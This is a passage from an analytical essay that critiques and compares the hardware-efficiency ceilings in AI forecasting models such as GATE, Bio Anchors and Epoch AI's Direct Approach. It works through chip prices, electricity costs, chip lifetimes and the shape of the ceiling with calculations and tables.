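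### The price of the chip

The owner of a chip has to buy it as well as power it, and GATE's conversion leaves out the purchase. With both costs included, the calculation becomes:

1/H = P/F + T/(e × b)

Here H is hardware efficiency in FLOP per year per dollar, P is the price of a chip, F is the number of operations it performs in a year, T is its life in years, e is FLOP per joule and b is joules per dollar. The first term on the right is the cost of the chip and the second is the cost of its electricity, each divided by the chip's yearly output. GATE's ceiling is the value of H when the first term is zero.

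At present, AI chips cost much more than the electricity to run them. An H100 costs about $30,000, while running it at its rated 700 watts for a year costs about $613 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Rental prices suggest the same thing. Davidson gives $1 an hour as the price of renting an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The A100 draws up to 400 watts, so electricity would account for about four cents of that dollar.

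GATE expresses both the starting level and the ceiling of hardware efficiency in FLOP per year per dollar, but it bases the starting level only on the chip's purchase price and the ceiling only on the cost of electricity. It defines hardware efficiency as computation per year per dollar of hardware investment. On a literal reading of that definition, electricity sets no limit, because a chip that cost one dollar and used a thousand dollars of electricity would rate as extremely efficient. The ceiling makes sense only if the dollar covers the full cost of owning and running the hardware.

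Even then, GATE's ceiling requires very cheap chips. An H100 performs about 3e23 operations in ten years of continuous use. At the default ceiling, a machine that performed as many operations would cost 32 cents over its lifetime, including 18 cents for electricity.

Better energy efficiency would provide much of the necessary fall in the cost of computation. A 700-watt chip that reached 5e15 FLOP/J would perform 3.5e18 operations per second, 3,500 times as many as an H100. Over ten years of use, its electricity would cost $613 at one cent per kilowatt-hour and $6,132 at ten cents. The next table shows how much computation per dollar the chip would provide over those ten years at different purchase prices.

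| Price of the chip | FLOP per year per dollar, electricity at $0.01 per kWh | FLOP per year per dollar, electricity at $0.10 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 3.6e21 | 3.1e21 |
| $3,000 | 3.1e22 | 1.2e22 |
| $490 | 1.0e23 | 1.7e22 |
| Free | 1.8e23 | 1.8e22 |

A chip at the physical limit that still cost $30,000 would reach about 4% of GATE's default ceiling. To reach that ceiling, the chip would have to cost about $490, even with one-cent electricity and no spending on buildings or staff.

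These figures are still optimistic, because a real chip might run out of transistors before it used its 700 watts. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation per clock cycle, while a bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300. A chip of the same size filled with such multipliers and run at the same clock speed would perform about 490 times as many operations as an H100, and would use about 100 watts at the energy limit. At $30,000, it would provide around 5e20 FLOP per year per dollar, below the bottom of GATE's range. It would have to sell for about $70 to reach GATE's default.

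This shows that the cost of making a transistor can matter as much as the energy it uses, though this isn't a prediction, since future chips will have more transistors than the H100. GATE's formula has no term for the cost of making a transistor.

Chips could become much cheaper. Part of an H100's price is profit, which competition could reduce without any technical progress. A ceiling on efficiency would also help lower prices, because once designs stop improving, manufacturers can keep the same factories and designs in use for decades, and the price can fall towards the cost of materials, energy and upkeep. An economy in which AI and robots do most of the work might push those costs down further. But these reductions depend on manufacturing, and we can't work out how large they could be from the energy limit or the price of electricity.

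Other costs, which the ceiling leaves out, would remain. GATE's main text notes that large installations need cooling, power delivery, fast connections between chips, maintenance and specialised staff. Some costs, such as those of buildings and cooling equipment, have little to do with how good the chips are.

### One-cent electricity

The assumed fall in the electricity price from ten cents to one cent raises GATE's ceiling by a factor of ten. If electricity stayed at ten cents, the same steps would give 1.8e22 FLOP per year per dollar at 4 bits and 1.1e21 at 16 bits. GATE's derivation includes no source or argument for the lower price.

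A rough calculation shows how demanding a price of one cent per kilowatt-hour is. Suppose a solar plant produces a quarter of its rated output on average and lasts 30 years. Each kilowatt of capacity then generates about 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year, which sell for $21.90 at that price. At 5% interest, 30 years of that income is worth about $340 today. The whole plant, including land, grid connection and maintenance, would have to cost less than that per kilowatt. Large solar plants have generally cost more, but another few decades of falling prices could close the gap.

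But the derivation assumes that hardware runs around the clock, so daytime solar power isn't enough. Storing electricity for the night and moving it from sunny places to data centres both raise its price. Owners could instead run their chips only when electricity is cheap, but then expensive hardware sits idle for most of the day.

If the 700-watt chip from the table costs $30,000, it produces over three times as much computation per dollar running constantly on ten-cent electricity as it does running a quarter of the time on one-cent electricity. The intermittent one-cent electricity becomes the better choice only if the chip costs less than about $1,800, so it is most useful once chips have become very cheap.

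AI could raise or lower electricity prices. It could design better solar cells or reactors and automate their construction, but it would also increase demand. In a model where AI spending grows by orders of magnitude, data centres would compete with every other user for power, and the price might stay well above the cheapest plant's generating cost for a long time.

Thermodynamics doesn't set a minimum price for a joule, so one cent isn't a lower limit either. Electricity at a tenth of a cent would raise the 4-bit result to 1.8e24 FLOP per dollar. A ceiling in FLOP per dollar can therefore rise or fall without any change in physical limits.

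### Ten years of use

GATE spreads the cost of hardware over ten years when it calculates the ceiling, but elsewhere it assumes that hardware depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year. At that rate, the average chip lasts 3.3 years, and only about 5% of chips still work after ten.

The depreciation rate comes from a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years. The study covers one machine with an old generation of chips, so its results may not apply well to hardware at the end of the technology's development.

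GATE's depreciation rate already measures breakage and not obsolescence, so chips would have to become about three times as reliable to last ten years at the ceiling. Owners often replace chips because better ones have come along. Once hardware stops improving, they could keep chips until they broke, but this would not lower the breakage rate that GATE uses.

A shorter hardware life raises the ceiling in GATE's formula. A dollar of electricity powers the same 1.8e24 operations however quickly the owner uses it. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8e23 operations a year, and over 3.3 years it is 5.4e23. The two-year life in the Bio Anchors price data would give 9e23. With a shorter life, the owner gets more computation each year but has to spend the next dollar sooner.

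A shorter chip life brings a benefit that offsets the lost years only if electricity is the sole cost counted. If the price of the chip is the main cost, a chip that breaks early does the same computation per year while it works, but less over its whole life. Its yearly computation per dollar hardly changes, so there is no offsetting benefit.

Within GATE, the two assumptions together make the ceiling more conservative than its derivation implies. A dollar of hardware bought at the ceiling initially provides 1e23 operations a year, and this declines at a rate of 0.3 a year as chips fail. Its lifetime total is 3.3e23 operations, about a third of the 1e24 per dollar in the derivation. Replacing ten years with 3.3 in the derivation would remove the inconsistency and raise the default by half an order of magnitude, much less than the effects of precision and chip prices.

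### Maximising both factors at once

GATE's appendix warns that it is unclear whether maximising FLOP per joule and joules per dollar separately gives the greatest possible FLOP per dollar. Some other bottleneck might take effect before either reaches its limit.

Electricity prices and chip efficiency may not reach their limits together, because cheap electricity gives people less reason to save it. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses $613 of electricity in ten years, so a chip that used no electricity would be worth only about 2% more to its owner. Chipmakers would have little incentive to invest in efficiency until chips became far cheaper.

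Saving energy can also require more hardware. In a simple model, a chip that runs at half the speed can run at half the voltage, and each operation then takes a quarter of the energy. But the owner needs two of these slower chips to do the work of one at full speed. With H100s and electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, this would save about $460 over ten years but add $30,000 in hardware costs, so the owner would choose the faster, less efficient chip. The lowest voltages in Ho and colleagues' estimate would make commercial sense only if transistors were so cheap that slowing them down cost almost nothing.

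This problem can only make the ceiling too high. The largest value of a product can't exceed the product of the largest values of its factors, and extra costs such as the chip reduce computation per dollar further. GATE's uncertainty range is nevertheless symmetrical, extending two orders of magnitude on either side of the default.

It doesn't specify what probability this range should contain. Two standard deviations of Ho and colleagues' estimate span 1.4 orders of magnitude in each direction, which covers much of the range before electricity prices or hardware lifetimes add any uncertainty.

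With 16-bit operations and electricity still at ten cents, the result is 1.1e21 operations per dollar, almost exactly the bottom of the range. This calculation treats the chip as free, and adding a substantial purchase price would take the result below the range. For a forecaster who counts in 16-bit operations and expects only conventional chips, a central value of 1e22 or lower is easier to defend than GATE's 1e23.

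The top of the range, 1e25 FLOP per year per dollar, requires about 2.8e17 FLOP/J if electricity costs one cent per kWh and the hardware is used for ten years. That is some 60 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate and 2.5 standard deviations above it. Cheaper electricity or a shorter hardware life would reduce the requirement, but GATE describes the parameter as a limit for current CMOS technology, and the top of its range is close to the most that technology could plausibly achieve.

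A forecaster who expects AI to invent different hardware might start instead from the 3e19 FLOP/J that Forethought estimates for 8-bit operations on computers that erase information. The same steps give about 1e27 FLOP per year per dollar, a hundred times the highest value in GATE's range. At that efficiency, the electricity for ten years of an H100's output would cost about three thousandths of a cent. Nearly all of the cost would be the price of the hardware, which the formula omits.

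## Measuring the headroom from today's chips

To measure headroom, a forecaster needs a starting level as well as a ceiling. The speed and approximate price of a current chip are easy to look up, but different reasonable choices about what to count can change the starting level by more than a factor of ten.

*GATE* takes its starting level from the H100. The appendix divides the operations the chip can perform in a year by its purchase price:

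(1e15 FLOP/s × 3.15e7 seconds) ÷ $40,000 = 7.9e17 FLOP per year per dollar

GATE rounds this to 1e18, which also fits the $30,000 price in its main text. Users can set the starting level from 1e17 to 1e19. Together with the range for the ceiling, this allows two to eight orders of magnitude of headroom, with a default of five.

### What the starting level counts

GATE's figure is for someone buying one or a few chips. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that speed per dollar of purchase price commonly leaves out the cost of operating the hardware. A rental price includes that cost, along with the building, the staff and the owner's profit.

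Davidson's example in the *Takeoff speeds report* is an A100 that rents for $1 an hour and performs about 1e14 FLOP per second, which gives 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar. GATE's starting level covers only one year of use. If the H100 lasts 3.3 years, as GATE's depreciation rate implies, each dollar of its price buys about 3.3e18 FLOP over its life, roughly nine times Davidson's figure.

Speed accounts for about a factor of three of that difference. Nvidia rates the A100 at 3.1e14 16-bit operations per second, and Davidson counts only a third of that. The other factor of three comes from the newer chip and from everything a rental price includes.

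If the cooling, networking and power supply for a large installation cost as much as its chips, the starting level falls by half. This adds to the headroom only if those costs can shrink along with chip costs. Otherwise, they lower the ceiling by much more than they lower the starting level.

The gap between rated and achieved speed is often larger. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* puts typical utilisation (the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves) at 35–50% for well-optimised work and as low as 10–20% for other work.

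Chips fall short of their rated speed partly because their arithmetic circuits have to wait for data. *System Assumptions* gives the calculation for an H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. To run at full speed, it has to perform about 295 operations on each byte it reads. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 1,365 operations per byte, which is more than enough. A language model writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for a single user performs only about one operation per byte, which limits the chip to around 0.3% of its rated speed. Companies reach much higher speeds by serving many users at once, since the chip can then use each byte it reads for all of them.

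Utilisation doesn't affect headroom if it is the same for today's chips as for chips at the ceiling. GATE is consistent in this way, because it uses rated speed for the starting level and an almost ideal arithmetic unit for the ceiling. But if utilisation rose from 40% to nearly 100%, AI developers would get nearly 2.5 times as much useful computation from the same chips, and GATE doesn't include that gain. Utilisation could also fall if memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, which would make the useful headroom smaller than the rated headroom.

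Precision can change the starting level more than any of these. The H100's successor, the B200, has circuits for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia rates it at about 9e15 operations per second at that precision, four times its 16-bit speed.

The next table shows how the starting level depends on these choices. Every row uses GATE's default ceiling of 1e23, and the B200 rows use an assumed price of $35,000.

| What the modeller counts | FLOP per year per dollar | Orders of magnitude below the ceiling |
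|---|---|---|
| H100 at $40,000, rated 16-bit speed | 7.9e17 | 5.1 |
| H100 at $30,000, rated 16-bit speed | 1.05e18 | 5.0 |
| H100 at $40,000, 40% utilisation | 3.2e17 | 5.5 |
| H100 at $40,000, plus $40,000 of other equipment | 3.9e17 | 5.4 |
| H100 at $40,000, rated 8-bit speed | 1.6e18 | 4.8 |
| B200, rated 16-bit speed | 2.0e18 | 4.7 |
| B200, rated 4-bit speed | 8.1e18 | 4.1 |

The same problem affects headroom in FLOP per joule. The 6.5 orders of magnitude that Forethought finds for 8-bit operations depend on a starting figure of 1e13 FLOP/J. An H100 running at its rated 8-bit speed and 700 watts achieves 2.8e12 FLOP/J, so its headroom is about seven orders of magnitude. The B200 gets close to 1e13 FLOP/J only with 4-bit numbers.

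### How much headroom chips have used since 2025

GATE's simulations begin at the start of 2025, about when the B200 reached customers. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25e15 16-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the chip would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. At $35,000, it provides 2.0e18 FLOP per year per dollar, 2.6 times as much as the H100 at $40,000. By this measure, chips have improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude out of GATE's five, or 0.3 if the comparison starts from GATE's rounded 1e18.

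The H100 dates from 2022, so some of this progress came before GATE's starting date. Past trends suggest a smaller gain since then. GATE's default settings start hardware efficiency growth at 27.5% a year, which doubles efficiency every two and a half years. At that rate, it would have risen about 1.6-fold between January 2025 and October 2026, using up 0.2 orders of magnitude of the headroom.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. The number of 32-bit operations GPUs performed per joule doubled roughly every 2.7 years for about 15 years up to 2023. The B200 performs about 2.25e12 16-bit operations per joule, 1.6 times as many as the H100. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the 16-bit limit is about 130 times the B200's efficiency, down from about 207 times the H100's.

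At 4 bits, the B200 provides about ten times as much computation per dollar as GATE's starting chip does at 16 bits. Since GATE's ceiling is for 4-bit operations, chips have arguably already used one order of magnitude, or a fifth, of the headroom.

Nvidia's next chip, the B300, is about 50% faster than the B200 at 4 bits but about the same speed at 16 bits. Forecasters could therefore conclude that speed per chip is improving rapidly or has stopped improving, depending on whether they count 4-bit or 16-bit operations. Which measure is more useful for AI development depends on how much of the work developers can do with 4-bit numbers, and that may differ between training and running a system.

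Chip prices also depend on demand. If a shortage raised the price of a B200 to $60,000, its 16-bit computation per dollar would fall to 1.2e18. This would erase most of the measured progress since the H100 until the shortage ended, even though the chips had not changed. A model whose starting level is based on prices during a boom can therefore overstate how much the technology can still improve.

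*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a review by an analyst named Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the annual growth of effective compute. The review used Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025 and projections of what AI companies plan to do. Effective compute also grows through higher spending, longer training runs and better algorithms, so its growth could exceed their forecasts even if chips improved exactly as they expected. Only the growth that comes from cheaper computation uses up hardware headroom.

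### Where GATE's five orders of magnitude come from

GATE's starting level and ceiling differ in costs and precision as well as energy efficiency. A forecaster can therefore split the headroom into four steps, starting with a $40,000 H100 that draws 700 watts and changing one assumption at a time.

The first step replaces the price of the chip with the cost of its electricity. Ten years of electricity for an H100 costs $6,132 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip costs 6.5 times as much, so this step raises computation per dollar 6.5-fold. The second step lowers the electricity price to one cent per kilowatt-hour, which raises computation per dollar another tenfold.

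The third step raises energy efficiency by a factor of 210, from the H100's 1.4e12 FLOP/J to the 3e14 FLOP/J that GATE gives as the limit for 16-bit operations. Switching to 4-bit operations, which have a limit of 5e15 FLOP/J, gives the final factor of about 17.

| Change | Factor | Orders of magnitude | FLOP per year per dollar afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: $40,000 H100 | | | 7.9e17 |
| Electricity becomes the only cost | 6.5 | 0.81 | 5.1e18 |
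| Electricity falls from ten cents to one | 10 | 1.00 | 5.1e19 |
| Energy efficiency reaches the 16-bit limit | 210 | 2.32 | 1.1e22 |
| Operations use 4 bits | 17 | 1.22 | 1.8e23 |
| Total | about 230,000 | 5.36 | |

GATE rounds the starting level up and the ceiling down, which reduces the total to 100,000.

On these figures, better energy efficiency at a fixed precision provides 43% of the headroom, measured in orders of magnitude. This is the part of the estimate that physics directly supports. The two steps that depend on prices provide 34%, and the change in precision provides the remaining 23%.

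This share depends on Ho and colleagues' assumption that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. The last two steps together always multiply efficiency by 3,500, because that is the ratio of the 4-bit limit to the H100's efficiency at 16 bits. The quadratic assumption affects only how that factor is divided between them. If energy rose in proportion to the number of bits, moving from 16 bits to 4 would provide a factor of 4, and better energy efficiency would provide the remaining factor of 875. Energy efficiency would then account for 55% of the headroom.

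The B200's speeds fit the proportional assumption better, since using 4-bit numbers makes it four times faster. Like the H100's speeds, they are only weak evidence about the ultimate limit, but they make "about half" a safer description of the physical share than "less than half". The factor of 65 from the two price steps is the same either way.

The gains from the price steps also depend on each other. If electricity fell from ten cents to one cent per kilowatt-hour, the total cost of owning and powering a $40,000 H100 for ten years would fall from $46,132 to $40,613, giving the owner only 14% more computation per dollar. The same drop would give close to a tenfold gain only if chips were so cheap that electricity made up nearly the whole cost.

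The 5.4 orders of magnitude include gains from cheaper power and manufacturing, so they don't measure how much chip designers have left to discover. GATE still treats them all as the result of research spending on hardware. It calibrates how fast that research raises hardware efficiency from the history of GPUs, which improved mainly for reasons other than cheaper electricity.

### How Cotra chose the limit in Bio Anchors

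Bio Anchors has the same kind of headroom but derives it without estimating FLOP per joule. According to a brief summary in Epoch AI's forecast of GPU performance, Cotra considered how far transistors could still shrink, how much chips could gain from specialising in AI, and how much more cheaply the industry could make and run them. She concluded that the cost of computation would fall by around six orders of magnitude from its 2020 level and then level off.

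The figures in one version of the Bio Anchors input sheet fit this description only roughly. The sheet's maximum of 1e24 FLOP per dollar is 6.4 orders of magnitude above its 2025 level of 4e17. Projecting back to 2020 at the model's usual rate gives 1e17 FLOP per dollar, seven orders of magnitude below the maximum.

The input sheet's starting level has proved fairly accurate. Cotra assumed that chips achieve about a third of their rated speed, and her price data are based on a two-year chip life. Under those assumptions, a $40,000 H100 provides 5.3e17 FLOP per dollar, slightly more than the 4e17 she expected for 2025.

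The maximum is much harder to check. The same forecast cites a 2021 analysis by Veedrac, a blogger, who argued that chipmakers could increase transistor density another 20- to 100-fold, or 1.3 to 2 orders of magnitude, depending on whether they can stack layers of circuits cheaply. Epoch AI later allowed for up to 2.4 more from specialisation. Together these make 3.7 to 4.4, so a limit 6.4 orders of magnitude above the starting level needs another two or more from cheaper manufacturing, longer chip lives and similar savings. Those savings are possible, but evidence about transistors supports them least.

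Cotra seems to have considered this part of her model fairly rough. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that she spent most of her time estimating how much computation transformative AI would need, and relatively little forecasting the price of computation. This was sensible because her estimates of the computation needed covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, so an error of one order of magnitude in the limit would often have made little difference. At the rate of progress in her model, computation also wouldn't reach the limit until about 2078.

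### The limit in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model

In 2023, Epoch AI published a model that estimates when developers will be able to afford transformative AI. It uses the Direct Approach, which estimates the computation required from how language model performance improves with scale. The model has no explicit maximum for FLOP per dollar, but its other assumptions imply one.

It calculates computation per dollar as:

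FLOP per dollar = speed of a top GPU × useful life in seconds ÷ $5,000

The price stays at $5,000 forever. Speed follows the GPU forecast by Epoch AI's Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, which levels off at 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second. Specialising chips for AI can multiply this speed by at most 250.

Epoch AI based the cap on experience with Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The first TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as GPUs of its time that lacked special circuits for AI, and later versions were another order of magnitude faster. Epoch AI thought it plausible that more of these circuits and lower precision could together add one or two orders of magnitude. It set the cap slightly above that range, at 2.4 orders of magnitude.

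A GPU's useful life depends on how fast new ones improve. If speed rises by a fraction r each year, owners keep a GPU for 1.2/(r + 0.1) years. That is three years when speed rises 30% a year, and 12 years when progress stops.

At the limit, a GPU performs between 2.5e16 and 2.5e17 operations per second and lasts 12 years. Dividing its lifetime output by $5,000 gives a ceiling of about 2e21 to 2e22 FLOP per dollar. The 2023 level is 4e17, so the headroom is 3.7 to 4.7 orders of magnitude. Specialisation accounts for 2.4 of these, longer use for 0.6, and faster general-purpose GPUs for only 0.7 to 1.7.

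(The formulas in Epoch AI's appendix don't quite match this. The one for specialisation takes the larger of the trend and the cap, which would give every GPU at least the full 250-fold gain from the start. The one for useful life uses the ratio of one year's speed to the last, where the text uses the growth rate. The calculation here follows the text.)

The ceiling is fairly consistent with the energy limits. If the fastest of these GPUs drew 700 watts, it would perform 3.6e14 operations per joule, just above Ho and colleagues' central estimate for 16-bit operations. The fixed price of $5,000 is harder to justify, since the H100 already costs at least six times as much. However, Epoch AI chose $5,000 because it reproduces the computation per dollar that developers were getting in large training runs. The model also leaves out electricity, which would cost about $7,400 over 12 years at 700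 watts and ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Including it would lower the ceiling by a factor of about 2.5.

The general limit on GPUs also takes effect early, in about 2033. In the median case, specialisation adds about a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, so its gains reach the cap in the mid-2040s, about 24 years after 2022.

The GPU forecast also includes a ceiling in FLOP per dollar, but forecasters shouldn't use it because it appears to be miscalculated. It gives 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar for the limiting GPUs, assuming constant prices and three years of use. A GPU performing 1e14 operations per second would perform 9.5e21 in three years, so these figures appear to be the lifetime output of one GPU, before dividing by its price. Dividing by a price of $5,000 would give 2e18 to 2e19 FLOP per dollar.

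### Comparing the models

The next table puts the four models together. Figures in FLOP per dollar cover a chip's whole life, while GATE's cover one year.

| Model | Starting level | Ceiling | Units | Headroom (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | 4e17 in 2025 | 1e24 | FLOP per dollar | 6.4 |
| FTM (2023) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | FLOP per dollar | Unconfirmed |
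| Direct Approach (2023) | 4e17 in 2023 | 2e21 to 2e22 (implied) | FLOP per dollar | 3.7 to 4.7 |
| GATE (2025) | 1e18 in 2025 | 1e23 | FLOP per year per dollar | 5.0 |

Davidson's A100 example suggests that a few times 1e17 FLOP per dollar would have been a reasonable 2023 starting level for the FTM. But he uses the example to show what running a human-sized AI might cost, so the figure may not match the model's input.

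Comparisons like this are difficult when sources use different units. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with forecasts from a tournament that asked for the price of a billion operations per second. Because that is a price for speed, converting it to FLOP per dollar requires assuming how long the hardware lasts.

GATE's ceiling is about 1e24 FLOP per dollar before it is spread over ten years, the same as the maximum in Bio Anchors. The two figures come from quite different methods, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because GATE's ceiling would be about ten times lower for 16-bit operations.

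The Direct Approach ceiling is 50 to 500 times lower than either of the other two, mainly because of what it assumes about price. A chip in the Direct Approach model always costs $5,000, while GATE's ceiling assumes that hardware costs almost nothing. Physical limits don't explain the gap, since Ho and colleagues' estimate would allow the Direct Approach GPUs to exist at ordinary power levels. A forecaster's choice between these ceilings therefore depends mostly on how cheap they expect chips to become to manufacture.

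The models also differ in when hardware efficiency reaches its limit. The Direct Approach model reaches it in the mid-2040s and Bio Anchors in the late 2070s. At GATE's initial growth rate, five orders of magnitude of headroom would last about 42 years, until around 2067. Research spending that grows with AI would bring this date forward, and GATE's slowdown near the ceiling would push it back.

A model doesn't need a ceiling if it takes the growth of computation from an outside forecast instead of simulating hardware research. AI then can't speed up chip progress within the model, so a feedback loop can't produce impossible chips. The forecast still has to stay within physical limits, which is easy to check over a decade or two. At 27.5% a year, 20 years of progress would multiply computation per dollar by about 245 (2.4 orders of magnitude), which is less than the headroom in any of the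 three models whose ceilings are known.

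## Choosing how the ceiling takes effect

A forecast's starting level and ceiling don't determine the path between them. With a hard cap, chips improve at full speed until they reach the ceiling and then stop improving. With a gradual ceiling, progress slows before chips reach it, and the modeller has to decide how early the slowdown begins and how steep it is. In GATE, the slowdown begins on the first day of the simulation.

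### The law of hardware progress

Without a ceiling, *GATE* calculates the growth of hardware efficiency as:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is hardware efficiency and I is annual spending on hardware research. The exponent λ sets how much faster chips improve when spending rises. The exponent φ sets how much harder the next improvement becomes as chips get better. The constant θ scales the result so the model starts at a realistic growth rate.

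| Input | Default | Range users can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting efficiency, H | 1e18 FLOP per year per dollar | 1e17 to 1e19 |
| Starting research spending, I | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion |
| Returns to spending, λ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| Ideas getting harder to find, φ | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Scaling constant, θ | 0.192 | 0.001 to 1,000 |

The spending figure is a rough guess. Epoch AI started from Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed about 100 firms, with the second-largest budget half the size of Intel's, the third-largest a third the size of Intel's, and so on. The total is about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up.

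The default for λ starts from 0.4, an estimate of how progress on the chess program Stockfish responded to extra research labour. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35 because extra money buys less than a proportional amount of extra labour. The return to spending is therefore very low. If companies double their research budgets, chips improve only 10% faster. If the world spent its entire 2024 output of about $110 trillion on hardware research, the rate of improvement would rise from 27.5% a year to about 73%.

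A low λ makes sense while research depends on scarce human experts. If AI could do the work, money would turn into research labour much more easily, and λ should rise. But GATE keeps λ constant during a run, so a user who expects AI to take over chip research has to choose a value that is too high for the early years or too low for the later ones.

With φ at its default, a tenfold improvement in chips lowers the growth rate by 16% if spending stays the same, and a 100,000-fold improvement lowers it by 59%. Research budgets therefore have to keep growing to maintain the growth rate.

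Epoch AI derived φ from Davidson's finding that each doubling of cumulative research spending came with about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The equivalent long-run figure in GATE's law is λ/φ. Epoch AI divided 0.4 by 5.2 to get φ but then used 0.14 for λ, so the defaults imply only 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency for each doubling of spending, about a third of what Davidson found. Using 0.14 in both places would give a φ of 0.027, and five orders of magnitude of progress would then lower growth by 27% instead of 59%. Under GATE's defaults, hardware progress therefore slows considerably as efficiency improves, even before the ceiling takes effect.

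The last constant, θ, follows from the others. Epoch AI took 27.5% a year as the current growth rate and solved the equation for θ:

0.275 × (1e18)^0.0769 × (1e11)^(−0.14) = 0.192

### GATE's ceiling factor

To add the ceiling, GATE multiplies this growth rate by the share of the headroom that remains:

ceiling factor = (log Hmax − log H) ÷ (log Hmax − log H0)

Hmax is the ceiling and H0 is the starting level. The factor is 1 at the start and falls linearly with the logarithm of H, reaching 0 at the ceiling. With five orders of magnitude of headroom, it cuts growth by 20% after the first order of magnitude and by half after 2.5.

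The next table combines the factor with the effect of φ, using GATE's defaults and holding research spending at $100 billion a year.

| Orders of magnitude gained | Growth left after ideas get harder to find | Growth left after the ceiling factor | Both together | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 84% | 80% | 67% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 64% | 50% | 32% | 9% |
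| 4 | 49% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Because λ is so low, spending more on research does little to counter this. To keep growth at 27.5% after one order of magnitude of progress, companies would have to spend about 17 times as much on research, or $1.7 trillion a year. A factor of about 3.5 makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and the remaining factor of five makes up for the ceiling.

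Every order of magnitude counts equally in the ceiling factor. Going from 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP per year per dollar uses up a fifth of the headroom, and so does going from 1e22 to 1e23, even though chips at 1e19 are still ten thousand times below the limit. Epoch AI justifies having a ceiling by citing physical limits such as the Landauer limit and the speed of light. It doesn't offer evidence for this particular shape, which it presents as a flexible way to test different beliefs about the limits. The slider lets users change the ceiling's height but not how growth approaches it.

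GATE uses the same rule for software. Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, wrote that it wasn't clear to him how it handled the fall in returns to software research near the limits, which he considered one of the most important questions about takeoff. The equations do specify this, with growth falling in proportion to the remaining headroom. But if that relationship is wrong, it introduces errors in both hardware and software, which add up in effective compute.

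### How the other models apply their limits

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the FTM calculates the amount of hardware research from the available equipment, labour and effective compute, then calculates how much that research improves chips. Davidson made the returns to research shrink towards zero as FLOP per dollar nears its limit, so the ceiling takes effect gradually. The exact formula matters a good deal but is unconfirmed.

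If returns shrank in proportion to the remaining headroom, as in GATE, a doubling of cumulative research would bring 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar at the start but 2.6 halfway to the ceiling. With five orders of magnitude of headroom, cumulative research would then have to grow to about 35 times its starting level to gain the first four, compared with about six times without a ceiling. If returns stayed near 5.2 until the last order of magnitude, the multiple would be much closer to six.

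Bio Anchors comes closest to a hard cap, since FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years until it levels off. It is unconfirmed whether growth slows gradually just before the limit, but the steady doubling until then means the limit has little influence for decades. FLOP per dollar would rise by 3.0 orders of magnitude from 2025 to 2050. If Bio Anchors used GATE's ceiling factor with the same 6.4 orders of magnitude of headroom, the rise would be 2.4 orders of magnitude, so a dollar in 2050 would buy about a quarter as much computation.

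In Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, the forecast for general-purpose GPUs flattens gradually, while gains from specialisation have a hard cap of 250 times. Longer use of each GPU offsets some of the progress lost as speeds level off.

For algorithms and spending, the same model uses a smoother limit:

limited value = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

Here v is the value the trend would give and L is the limit. The formula barely changes the trend until it gets close to the limit. When the trend is at a tenth of the limit, the formula lowers the value by only 5%. When the trend reaches the limit, the formula gives 63% of the limit. Growth falls to half its normal rate only when the resulting value is about 72% of the limit, or 0.15 orders of magnitude below it.

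In GATE, if chips start five orders of magnitude below the limit, growth falls to half its initial rate when they reach 0.3% of the limit. Both of Epoch AI's formulas slow growth gradually, but the Direct Approach formula behaves much more like a hard cap for most of the path.

### A worked comparison

To see the difference, suppose research would improve hardware efficiency by a fixed 1.19 orders of magnitude a year if there were no ceiling. This is ten times GATE's initial rate and slightly faster than the median pace in Davidson's runs one year before full automation. GATE could hardly reach this rate with the default λ, because spending all of today's world output on research would produce less than a third of it, but it could if a user raised λ.

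Under a hard cap, the gain in orders of magnitude after t years is 1.19t until it equals the headroom. Under GATE's rule, it is:

gain = headroom × (1 − e^(−1.19t / headroom))

With five orders of magnitude of headroom, the hard cap gives a gain of 5.0 orders of magnitude after five years and GATE's rule gives about 3.5, so chips are about 30 times as efficient under the hard cap. The next table shows how long it takes to reach various gains under each rule, and under a version that applies the Direct Approach's smooth limit to hardware.

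| Gain in orders of magnitude | Hard cap (years) | Smooth limit from the Direct Approach (years) | GATE's rule (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 16.4 |

The three rules barely differ over the first order of magnitude. By the fourth, GATE's rule takes twice as long as the others, and it takes almost ten more years to gain the next 0.9 orders of magnitude.

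The rule also changes how much the height of the ceiling matters, and when.

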